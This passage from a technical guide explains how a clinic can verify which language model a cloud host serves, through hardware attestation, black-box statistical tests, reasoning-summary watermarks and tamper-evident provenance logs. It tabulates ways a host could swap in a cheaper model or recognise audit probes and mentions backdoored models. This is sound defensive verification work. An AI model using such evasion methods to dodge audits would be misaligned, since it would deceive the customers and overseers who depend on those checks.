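Otherwise, the clinic can require a signed statement of deletion, which at least gives it grounds for a legal claim if a copy turns up. Revoking N1's credential and access tokens keeps a leftover copy from acting as N1 at any service that checks them, but Provider A could still read the patients' appointments in N1's old memory.

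## Using hardware attestation to check what a host is running

When the clinic moves N1 in week three, Provider B signs a statement of what it has loaded, but the clinic has only Provider B's word that the statement is true. Hardware attestation offers better evidence because the processor records which software started on it and signs the record with a key that Provider B's staff and software are not supposed to be able to use.

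This requires a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. On cloud servers it usually holds a whole confidential virtual machine (VM). Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The hardware encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the host's software never has, so Provider B can start the VM or shut it down but shouldn't be able to read or change its contents.

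### Measuring, signing and comparing

When the VM starts, the processor hashes the initial contents of its memory. Engineers call the resulting digest a *measurement*. Software in the VM can also record files that it loads later, by adding their digests to a special register that nobody can overwrite. To add a digest h to a register R, the hardware computes

R_new = H(R_old ∥ h)

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every digest added and on their order. If the VM loaded the wrong model and then the right one, the register would not match the expected value.

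Intel's technology has four of these registers. AMD's measures only what the VM contains at start-up, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), so an AMD machine needs extra software inside the VM to record anything loaded later.

The processor, or protected software from its maker, then puts the measurements into an *attestation report* and signs it. The report also includes the firmware version and a small field that the VM can fill with its own data. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation when running a language model, work similarly. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the GPU creates an attestation key when it boots and signs the public half with an identity key built into the device, which certificates link to NVIDIA.

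Finally, someone outside the machine checks the signature and certificates, and compares the measurements with *reference values*, the measurements the approved software should produce. Beforehand, they send a fresh random number that the report must include, so that a host can't reuse an old report.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the IETF's common vocabulary for this process, known as RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). It has three main roles:

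- The *Attester* produces evidence about its own state. For the clinic, this is the machine at Provider B.
- The *Verifier* judges the evidence and issues a result. The clinic's signing service can do this.
- The *Relying Party* uses the result to make a decision, as the laboratory does when it accepts or refuses N1's request.

The Verifier needs reference values from whoever supplies the software, and certificates from the chip maker. One organisation can fill several roles, but the host should not be the Verifier. If Provider B checked its own machine and told the laboratory only that it had passed, the laboratory would still have to trust Provider B.

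RATS also covers machines with several parts. In a layered design, each piece of software measures the next one before starting it, beginning with code that is hard to change. In a composite device, one part collects evidence from the others and sends it all to the Verifier. A server with a confidential VM and a GPU is a composite device, since the processor's report alone doesn't establish the GPU's state.

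### One answer from the booking assistant

For deployment D3, the clinic prepares a VM image, a file with everything the VM needs to start. It contains the serving software, the system prompt, the tool definitions, V1's manifest and a small program called the loader. It leaves out the 140 GB of weights, which the loader fetches later. The clinic built the image, so it can calculate the expected measurement in advance.

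1. Provider B starts the image, and the processor measures it.
2. Software in the VM asks the GPU for its own report. It checks that NVIDIA made the GPU, that the firmware is acceptable and that the GPU is in confidential mode, which protects the weights in its memory. It then opens an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. The loader copies the 28 weight files into protected memory, hashes them and compares the digests with the manifest. If one doesn't match, it stops. If they all match, it adds the manifest's digest to the register and sends the weights to the GPU.
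4. The VM creates a temporary pair of keys. It requests a report from the processor that includes a hash of the temporary public key and a random number from the clinic, and sends both hardware reports to the clinic.
5. The clinic's service checks everything. If all the values match, it releases a signing key, encrypted so that only this VM can read it. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same pattern for a manufacturer that releases a model, or the key to decrypt one, only after attestation.
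6. A patient asks to move Thursday's appointment. The question travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM. The assistant answers, and the VM signs a hash of the question, the answer, the time and D3's identifier.

Anyone who checks that signature has evidence that the answer came from software the clinic approved, running with V1. If Provider B restarts the VM, the key disappears from memory and the new VM has to pass the same checks.

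N1's hourly credential already contains a public key, so the VM can create the key pair itself and the clinic doesn't need to send N1 a private key. The clinic can ask for a fresh attestation report before each renewal. The laboratory then only has to check the credential and signature, as it already does, but it relies on the clinic to have done the attestation properly. If the laboratory doesn't want to rely on the clinic, it can ask for the hardware reports and judge them itself.

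### Where another model could get in

Leaving out one check can be enough to let another model answer while all the others still pass.

| Gap | What Provider B could do | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The report covers the VM image but not the weights | Load a cheaper model into the approved image | Hash the weights at load and stop if they don't match |
| The loader hashes the files on disk and then reads them again | Change the files between the two reads | Hash the copy already in protected memory |
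| Nobody checks the GPU | Use a GPU in normal mode and alter the weights there | Require the GPU's report before loading |
| Start-up options are not measured | Have the software quantise V1 as it loads, or add an adapter | Measure the options and any adapters too |
| The approved software can contact any server | Have it fetch answers from a model elsewhere and sign them | Restrict its connections and review its code |
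| The image allows remote logins | Replace the model after the checks | Remove logins and debugging tools from the image |
| Nobody checks the signatures on answers | Send some patients to an ordinary machine | Have the recipient's software refuse unsigned answers |

The gap in the first row is probably the easiest to overlook, because a standard report covers the VM's contents at start-up and a language model's weights are usually loaded later. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not every deployment measures its model. A buyer told that a service "supports attestation" should therefore ask which digest in the evidence covers the weights.

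The manifest check alone would miss the quantisation in week four if the serving software quantised the model while loading it. Measuring the start-up options would expose the change, and the clinic could then withhold the key. It would be simpler for the loader to accept only saved V2 files that have their own manifest.

### What researchers have built

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential VM. A small monitor runs at the highest privilege level, the software that manages the agents runs below it, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest level. An agent therefore can't tamper with the code that measures it. Omega also enforces rules about which tools an agent may use, and logs each agent's actions.

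Omega divides attestation into stages so that it doesn't have to repeat all the work for each request. It measures the platform first, then the model and the agent's code, and finally the input and output of each task. Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. The system can reuse most of the earlier measurements, so for a long-running agent such as N1 it would mainly have to measure each task's input and output. The agent tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, and hashing the clinic's 70-billion-parameter model would probably take longer.

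On average, each agent turn took 7% longer on Omega than in ordinary VMs and 36% longer than in containers, neither of which had confidential protection. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own confidential VM. These comparisons leave out the time Omega spends calculating measurements. The introduction's claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments fits the VM comparison much better than the container comparison.

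The tested prototype also lacked the separation between privilege levels, and the researchers ran it without the measured start-up process. From a small benchmark, they estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03% overhead. They assume that the confidential hardware works correctly, and they exclude physical attacks, side channels (such as timing leaks) and attempts to shut the service down. They proved properties of the attestation protocol with an automated prover, but the proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's reports are sound.

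*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, an inference service that is closer to the booking assistant's six steps. Its main purpose is privacy. User data stays inside the confidential VM unless the service first records what it will send, to whom and why, in a log the user can inspect.

When CORDE starts, it checks the GPU before it lets the serving software run. A loader then compares the weights, tokenizer and configuration with digests fixed in the attested image. A separate protected service releases the key to saved conversations only to a copy of CORDE with the expected measurement. Users check the measured software and rely on it to check the GPU, rather than examining the GPU's evidence themselves.

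The researchers ran CORDE on Microsoft Azure with a 32-billion-parameter model and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Recording disclosures raised the average time over 723 agent tasks from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Both versions ran in confidential mode, so the increase doesn't include any slowdown from confidential computing. Like Omega's developers, the researchers assume that the host's software can't compromise the hardware, and they exclude side channels. They also assume that users or a trusted auditor have reviewed the code. They mainly tested the disclosure log and didn't try to swap the weights.

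Sokolov combined RATS with a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The operator's own software writes this record, so it can look perfect even if someone has swapped the model. To fix this, Sokolov puts a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random number into a signed hardware report, which also contains a digest for the model.

The experiment tested four cases. The expected model with a fresh report passed. The report for a different model digest had a valid signature but the wrong measurement, which exposed the change. An old report failed because it contained the wrong random number. A forged outcome attached to a genuine report also failed.

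However, Sokolov used a software imitation of a security chip, a made-up digest instead of a real model's hash, and a simplified verifier. As Sokolov acknowledges, the experiment shows only that the steps are feasible. It doesn't test whether real hardware would stop a dishonest host. The method also can't prove that an answer was the only one the model could have given, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

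### What it costs and who offers it

Published costs for confidential inference vary widely, mostly because of differences in hardware, software and workload.

| Test | Loss of throughput | Extra wait for the start of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 GPU, tuned software | Under 1% | – |
| Four B200 GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% | – |
| Eight B200 GPUs, tuned software | About 3% | – |
| One B200 GPU, standard software | 35–39% | – |
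| One H100 GPU, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| One H100 GPU, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% | 27.8% |
| One H100 GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, one request per second | Under 3% | About 40% |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the B200 results, which come from paired runs on one machine with only the confidential mode changed. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of technology, so an independent test of the lowest figures would be useful.

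The explanation for the high figures is convincing, though. The GPU calculates as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because the channel is encrypted. Producing the next word can take about 180 commands. In a synthetic test, sending commands one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. When the software recorded all the commands and replayed them as a unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Training has a higher overhead, 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data.

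The first two H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla Anonym, who ran their tests on Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the confidential speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, which gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. The last row, from Bodea and colleagues, shows that a lightly used service can keep nearly all its throughput while patients still wait longer for an answer to begin, though the increase from about 23 to 32 milliseconds is too small for a patient to notice.

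Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both offer confidential VMs with H100 GPUs. Microsoft has also announced a confidential inference service, and Shiina and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar ones. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves can produce attestations too, but these are less useful to a customer who doesn't trust Amazon, because they depend on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines.

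Memory may be a bigger obstacle for the clinic than speed. According to Wang and colleagues, Google requires a machine type with a single 80 GB H100 for this service, and V1's weights alone need 140 GB. The clinic would have to use the 70 GB quantised version there, which would leave little room for anything else. V1 would fit on a single B200, which has about 183 GB of usable memory.

### What the clinic still has to trust

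Sokolov writes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The clinic relies less on Provider B's word and more on several other parties.

Attestation depends on the chip maker to certify the keys, so a dishonest or careless maker could certify a device that doesn't protect anything. Honest makers also ship flawed products, as Google and Intel's review of Intel's software showed. The version number in each report lets a verifier reject machines that haven't installed a fix, but this only helps with flaws the verifier knows about.

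Someone who broke into the clinic's signing service could add a reference value for a different image, and a machine running that image would pass verification. The laboratory also has to consider that the clinic itself might be dishonest. To hide a cheaper model, the clinic could build an image around it and publish that image's measurement as the correct one.

Imamura (2026) argues in *Attestable Audit* that a digest of the measured software identifies the program but doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour. If the program is secret, an outsider can confirm only that something with the right digest is running. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against models with backdoors, but for the same reason it can stop only unapproved models, and an approved model with a backdoor would pass.

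Imamura's solution is to run two more programs in protected hardware. The first builds the secret software and issues a certificate linking the digest of the source code to the measurement of the finished program. The second audits the same source code and issues a certificate linking its digest to the audit results. An outsider checks that the source digests match and that the measurement in the first certificate is the one the running machine reports. The outsider then knows that the running program came from the audited code, without having seen either. The building and auditing programs have to be open to inspection, because otherwise the outsider would be trusting someone else's secret software.

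The method could also apply to weights, which need no building step. An auditor's program could test the clinic's secret model in protected hardware and attach the results to V1's digest. Imamura's prototype only ran a standard security checker on Python code, using an older Intel technology. Imamura acknowledges that a developer could abuse the method by running many audits and showing only the good ones. The laboratory or regulator should therefore decide in advance which audit it wants.

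### When the host is the suspect

Attestation also depends on the physical security of the machine. Rezabek and colleagues cite published attacks in which people with physical access to a server extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD both say their products are not designed to resist active tampering with the hardware.

That exclusion is reasonable if the clinic is worried about hackers on the internet or other customers on the same server, who can't get into the building. But it's a serious problem if the clinic suspects Provider B, which owns the building. With an extracted key, Provider B could sign a report for software that wasn't running. The clinic would see the right measurement and release its signing key, and a cheaper model could then answer the patients.

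Attestation still makes cheating much harder. Provider B could otherwise substitute a model by changing a setting, but with attestation it would have to tamper with its own servers or find an unknown flaw, and probably involve staff who might talk. A cloud company is unlikely to do that to save money on a booking assistant, but that assumption is less safe for a host that wants to hide a powerful model from a regulator.

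Rezabek and colleagues propose tying each confidential VM to a known data centre. Many servers have a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a separate security component that also records and signs measurements. Under this proposal, the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The verifier asks for reports from both the processor and the TPM and checks that they describe the same machine. This stops an operator from combining a genuine report from one machine with evidence from another. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved in a formal model that the link holds even if the host's software is malicious.

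How much this helps depends on who Provider B is. If it is a small company that says it rents its machines from Google, the clinic could confirm that the VM was in a Google data centre, where Provider B's staff presumably can't touch the hardware and Google would have no reason to help Provider B cheat. But if Provider B is Google, the certificate comes from the company being checked. The researchers accept this and treat the cloud company as a trusted third party, on the grounds that attacking its own customers would harm its reputation more than it could gain. That seems right for ordinary business, but it depends on someone discovering the attack, and a false report signed with a genuine key might leave no evidence that an outsider could detect.

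The chip maker can also revoke a key once it learns that someone has extracted it. Verifiers should check for revoked keys, though this doesn't protect against a theft that nobody has discovered.

A regulator might do better to send its own inspectors. Intel's reports include an identifier unique to the processor, so inspectors could list the processors they had seen in a data centre, seal the servers and tell verifiers to accept reports only from those processors. A key stolen from a processor somewhere else would then be useless. Nobody has tested this for identifying models, and it would be expensive because the inspectors would have to return whenever the host replaced a server. The host would also still control the building between visits. A cheaper precaution is to combine attestation with checks on the model's answers, such as statistical tests or recomputing a sample on another company's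 machines. These checks help because a stolen key doesn't make a different model give the same answers.

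## Checking a host that offers no attestation

If Provider B offers no attestation, because it has no confidential hardware or doesn't want to use it, the clinic and its auditor have to judge the model by its answers, since Provider B controls any label it attaches to the answers, such as a system_fingerprint.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe the problem as a comparison of two probability distributions. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt x can lead to many answers y, some more likely than others. The host is honest if

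P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

for the prompts that users send. P_spec is the probability that the promised model gives answer y, and P_actual is the probability that the host's service gives it. The auditor can't see P_actual and has to estimate it from samples, usually with a trusted copy of the promised model for comparison.

A host can make checking difficult by serving a quantised version of the promised model, which gives very similar answers. It can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and use the promised model for those. If a check relies on data the host publishes, the host can stop publishing it.

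How well a check works depends largely on how hard the host tries to evade it. A careless host makes a mistake, such as loading the wrong file, and hides nothing. A cost-cutting host swaps the model deliberately but won't spend much on avoiding detection. A determined host studies the checks and designs its service to pass them.

The obvious checks are weak even against the first two. Benchmark scores barely change when a host quantises a large model. Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama 3 70B on a standard knowledge test and 77.8% for its 8-bit version. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by original models from text written by 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

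### Comparing many answers

A single answer is weak evidence because the promised model might have given it too. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the host and one from a trusted copy. For any two answers, they count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). They then calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

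MMD = (average count within the host's answers) + (average count within the reference answers) − 2 × (average count between the two)

If answers agree at 12 positions on average within each collection but at only 9 between collections, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models it should be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the collections many times and recalculates the MMD each time.

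In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's answers differed from Llama 3 8B's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

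Those results are now out of date, and they don't show that 11 hosts were cheating, because the test can't identify the cause of a difference. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together didn't see the results before publication.

The test did worse in later experiments by Cai and colleagues, where it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance when the host used the 8-bit version for only 20% of answers.

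Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer from the host for each prompt:

1. The auditor sends the host 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations, which are hard to recognise as an audit.
2. The auditor's own copy of the promised model answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the promised model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token comes. (The score is the average logarithm of that position.)
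4. For each prompt, the auditor finds the rank of the host's score among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 30 of them, the rank is 0.30.
5. If the host runs the promised model, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test checks whether they are.

This would require the clinic to generate 10,000 reference answers of up to 30 tokens each, which is practical for anyone who can run V1.

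Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests the host diverted from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models. For the 8-bit versions, it was 0.13 for Llama and 0.049 for both Gemma and Mistral. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average 0.05 even if it could detect nothing, so this test failed completely on Gemma and Mistral. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of at least 0.86.

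Small technical faults can make these tests give wrong results. When Zhu and colleagues tried Gao's test on a Mistral service, it flagged the service every time because the host had dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the flagging rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test did not produce this error, but it needs the promised model's weights, and Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a host that knows exactly how it works.

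### Recognising a model from chosen questions

Distribution tests can show that the host's model differs from the promised one, but not which model it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model from its answers to as few as eight questions. It uses questions whose answers vary a lot between models but change little with the system prompt or sampling settings. A trained classifier then compares the answers with those of known models. It identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. The method doesn't need the model's weights, so it also works for closed models.

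Asking a model its name is much less reliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its developer. A host can also add a system prompt that specifies which name the model gives.

LLMmap looks weaker on harder tasks. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace models to their parents, and it ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases and in the top three in 11. Tracing parentage differs from LLMmap's original task, but the result suggests that LLMmap would be a poor way to confirm that V1 descends from V0.

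*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined LLMmap with Model Equality Testing to audit "shadow APIs", services that offer access to well-known models outside the developers' official channels. Both methods showed that the models one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini behaved differently from the official versions. But the paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a model is genuine, since a distribution test covers only the samples it examined. LLMmap's questions are also fixed and unusual, so a host could recognise them and answer with the promised model.

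### Honest hosts that change their settings

The tests above usually compare the host with the promised model in one configuration. This is reasonable if the customer chooses the prompt and sampling settings, but the host often chooses them. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, whose hosts may turn reasoning off, add a system prompt or use the developer's official 8-bit version without breaking any promise about the model.

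One study ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations and audited it with six existing methods. Every method wrongly flagged the honest host in at least one configuration. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test did so in every audit with reasoning switched off.

When Lu and colleagues compared hosts only with the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. A larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, and here the difference came from the settings.

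Ignoring small differences doesn't help either. Some permitted settings changed the agent's behaviour more than quantising the weights to 4 bits did, so a tolerance wide enough to clear every honest host missed the 4-bit version completely.

CertClaim instead starts from a *deployment contract*, a list of every configuration the host is allowed to use.

1. The auditor runs the promised model on coding tasks in each listed configuration.
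2. The auditor gives the host similar tasks and records several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which the agent reads, edits and tests files, and how many calls it makes. Separate short questions provide more evidence about the weights.
3. For each configuration g, the auditor calculates p_g, roughly the probability of seeing evidence this unusual from an honest host that uses g.
4. The auditor accuses the host only if the largest p_g is at most 0.05, which means that no permitted configuration explains the evidence.

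A single configuration has to explain all the evidence. Suppose Provider B's assistant words its answers like V1 with reasoning on, but makes as many calls as V1 with reasoning off. A V1 configuration could explain each fact separately, but no single configuration explains both. In audits of a 4-bit Qwen model running in a permitted configuration, this rule flagged the model every time, while a version that let each kind of evidence match a different configuration flagged it in two-thirds of audits.

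Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on three open-weight and five closed models, with substitutes that ranged from unrelated models to slightly altered copies. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest hosts, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes on average. At the same threshold, LLMmap detected 32% and Model Equality Testing detected 11%.

They also report that CertClaim kept false accusations within the 5% limit in all 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. Their standard is lenient, since a combination passes if the 95% confidence interval for its false accusation rate extends down to 5%. One combination passed with a measured rate of 7.1%.

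CertClaim performed worst on models made by blending the promised weights with those of a closely related model. When the open-weight model Devstral contained a small share of its predecessor's weights, its behaviour changed less than it did under permitted settings.

The method also depends on the contract listing every acceptable configuration. A host that honestly uses an unlisted one could be falsely accused. The clinic would have to decide, for example, whether Provider B may use an 8-bit version of V1. For closed models, the reference answers come from the developer's own service, so the check can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that quietly changes the model everywhere.

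Lu and colleagues tested hosts that tried to avoid detection. When a host diverted half of its traffic, one batch of tasks detected it in 88% to 100% of audits, depending on the model, and four batches detected it every time. A host that could recognise audits was a more serious threat. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier could identify at least 99.6% of further audits that used invented tasks, but it did no better than chance when the tasks were real problems from the same software projects as other users' requests. The clinic should therefore base its test prompts on the kinds of requests its patients make.

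### Recomputing the host's answers

An auditor with the weights can also repeat the host's calculation. The simplest way would be to always choose the most likely token, which removes the randomness, and compare the texts. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two models, the answers from commercial hosts never matched their own exactly. Different processors and serving software round numbers differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer.

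Some hosts return *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues call comparing these the strongest software check, although the values also vary slightly between machines. The check only works if the host provides them, and in March 2025, 4 of the 11 companies they surveyed provided none.

*DiFR* (2025) presents Token-DiFR, which keeps the randomness but makes it repeatable. The host and the auditor use the same seed. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random amount derived from the seed and chooses the token with the highest total. The auditor calculates the same totals and measures how far the host's token falls short:

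δ = (highest total) − (total for the host's token)

Suppose the assistant wrote "Thursday", but the auditor's machine gives "Friday" a total of 9.10 and "Thursday" 9.09. The difference of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If "Thursday" had a total of only 6.10, the difference of 3 would be much harder to explain. The auditor combines the differences over many tokens, so an occasional mismatch doesn't matter.

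With Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR reliably detected every misconfiguration in the test within a few thousand tokens, which might be a few dozen chats with patients. It also detected major misconfigurations when the host and the auditor used different GPU types. It works with an unmodified version of the serving engine vLLM.

The host has to use an agreed sampling method and seed. The clinic should choose the seeds itself, since Provider B might otherwise search for one that made a cheaper model's answer look right. This arrangement would let the clinic check ordinary conversations afterwards. Provider B wouldn't know which ones would be checked, so recognising auditors would no longer help it.

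TOPLOC, another scheme from 2025, requires more of the host. Lu and colleagues group it with methods in which the host commits to the computation behind every request. TOPLOC uses a *locality-sensitive hash*, which, unlike SHA-256, tends to produce similar hashes for similar inputs, so small rounding differences need not cause a mismatch.

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let anyone check an answer without having the weights or repeating the calculation. The host would prove that the answer came from weights with a published digest, which would be ideal for closed models. But generating the proof takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Newer systems target language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the overhead as substantial in 2025, and *AI Identification* put the practical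 limit far below the clinic's 70 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a current overhead figure for a model of that size.

### Marking summaries of reasoning

Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show users a short summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system that hides a mark in that summary. It needs the host's help during set-up but no access to the host's machines afterwards.

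For each model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The host switches the adapter on only for the summary, which leaves the answer almost unaffected. The auditor later counts the secret tokens and calculates

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count in the summary, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine summaries contain 90 secret tokens on average with a standard deviation of 7, a summary with 62 scores (62 − 90) / 7 = −4, which is strong evidence that another model wrote it.

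Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, SUMMARK detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. It was less consistent with quantised copies of the same model. It detected over 90% of 8-bit copies for three of the models, but between 4% and 45% for the smallest, depending on the subject.

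Shuffling sentences or deleting words hardly affected detection, but translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection to 79%. Forgery was a larger problem, and in the worst case a host that trained a cheaper model to imitate marked summaries fooled the auditor 63% of the time.

More fundamentally, the mark covers only the summary, not the answer, so Provider B could have a cheap model answer the patient and then use the promised model to write the summary. The scheme also assumes that the host can run the secret adapter without copying it, which may require a protected environment or a service run by the auditor. A host that can offer a protected environment might be able to offer attestation instead. SUMMARK therefore seems best suited to a host that has agreed to audits but won't let outsiders see its logs.

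### How many probes are enough

Suppose Provider B sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model, and the auditor has a probe that always recognises it. Each probe has a 95% chance of reaching the promised model and finding nothing wrong. If the probes are independent, the chance that all 59 of them miss the diversion is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. With 58 probes, it would be just over 5%. A host that wants to save a lot of money has to divert more, which makes it easier to catch. If Provider B diverted half of its requests, five probes would miss it only about 3% of the time.

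Real probes don't always detect the cheaper model. If each one detects it only 40% of the time, its chance of revealing the diversion falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, and 59 probes would miss the diversion 30% of the time. The auditor would need 149 probes to get the risk of missing it below 5%.

False alarms make cheating harder to detect. If each probe also has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging the promised model, an honest host has a 78% chance of at least one alarm in 149 probes. The auditor therefore can't accuse a host over a single alarm, and has to compare the total with what an honest host would produce. With 1,000 probes, an honest host would average 10 alarms and Provider B about 30. An auditor who accused every host with 17 or more alarms would falsely accuse about 3% of honest hosts and miss a host like Provider B less than 1% of the time.

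If the probes are again perfect, but Provider B recognises 90% of them and answers those with the promised model, only 0.5% of probes reach the cheaper model. Sending 59 probes would then miss it 74% of the time, and the auditor would need 598 for a 95% chance of detecting it. If Provider B recognises every probe, the auditor can't detect the cheaper model however many probes it sends.

The probes may not be independent either. If Provider B diverts requests only at night, or only for patients in one region, an auditor who sends every probe from one office at noon will find nothing. Probes should come from different accounts and places and at different times. Methods that need several answers, such as LLMmap with its eight questions, have another difficulty, because a host that routes each request separately may answer the questions with a mixture of models.

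### Matching the check to the host

The clinic has V1's weights, so it has more options than most customers. If Provider B accepts the clinic's seeds, the best choice is probably to recompute a random sample of ordinary chats. If Provider B refuses, the clinic can use the rank-based test without its help, but that test may well miss an 8-bit version of V1.

| Check | Host it suits | Open or closed weights | Main limitation |
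|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Careless, or cost-cutting with a large swap | Open; closed if the developer's own service provides reference answers | Weak when the host diverts only some requests |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Careless or cost-cutting | Open | Weak on 8-bit versions |
| LLMmap | Careless, or cost-cutting with an unrelated model | Both | The host can recognise the questions |
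| CertClaim | Careless or cost-cutting; some determined hosts | Both; closed only if the auditor trusts the developer's own service | Needs a full list of permitted settings |
| Token-DiFR | Careless or cost-cutting; perhaps determined if the customer chooses the seeds | Open, or closed if the auditor has the weights | The host must use the agreed sampling method |
| TOPLOC | Cost-cutting, if it agrees to take part | Open, or closed if the auditor has the weights | The host must commit to each computation |
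| SUMMARK | Cost-cutting, if it agrees to take part | Both, after the auditor has had access for set-up | Covers only the summary |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Determined, if it agrees to take part | Both | Probably too slow for large models |

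## Keeping provenance records that a host cannot quietly change

Attestation and tests of a model's answers help the clinic judge what Provider B is running now. They help much less when a patient complains in October about a booking from March and the only record of it is a log file that Provider B can edit without leaving a trace. The clinic therefore needs N1 to sign a provenance record at the time of each action, and other people to hold enough of that record to expose any later change.

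### The record of one booking

On the Tuesday of week three, a patient asks the chat assistant for a blood test. The assistant passes the task to N1, which sends a request to the laboratory. The fields below are inferred from what an investigator would later need to know.

| Field | Value for this booking |
|---|---|
| Instance | N1, with handover number 2 |
| Record number | 431 |
| Operator | The clinic |
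| Weights | Digest of V1's manifest |
| Configuration | Digest of C3's manifest |
| Deployment and host | D3, Provider B |
| Parent instance | N47, the patient's chat |
| Time | 14:05:10 UTC |
| Input | Digest of the task N1 received |
| Tool called | The laboratory's booking tool, with a digest of the settings N1 gave it |
| Output | Digest of the request N1 sent |
| Previous record | Digest of record 430 |
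| Signatures | N1's, with its credential, and Provider B's |

The laboratory replies after N1 has signed the record, so a digest of its reply goes into record 432. Provider B also signs because only it can see which weights and hardware it used. If those fields turn out to be false, Provider B can't blame the clinic's agent.

The record contains digests of the patient's request so that the clinic can show the record to outsiders without revealing medical details. As with the system prompt, the clinic should add a random string to the request before hashing it.

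Each record also contains the digest of the one before it. If Provider B changes record 200, that record's digest no longer matches the one stored in record 201, so Provider B has to rewrite every later record as well. A computer could do this in seconds if Provider B can read N1's private key, so the chain is only useful if someone else holds a recent digest for comparison.

### How a transparency log works

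A transparency log can hold those digests. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify one for website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. It lets a site's owner notice when an authority issues a certificate for the site to someone else. Laurie and colleagues point out that the same method could log any kind of data. An organisation other than the host should run the clinic's log.

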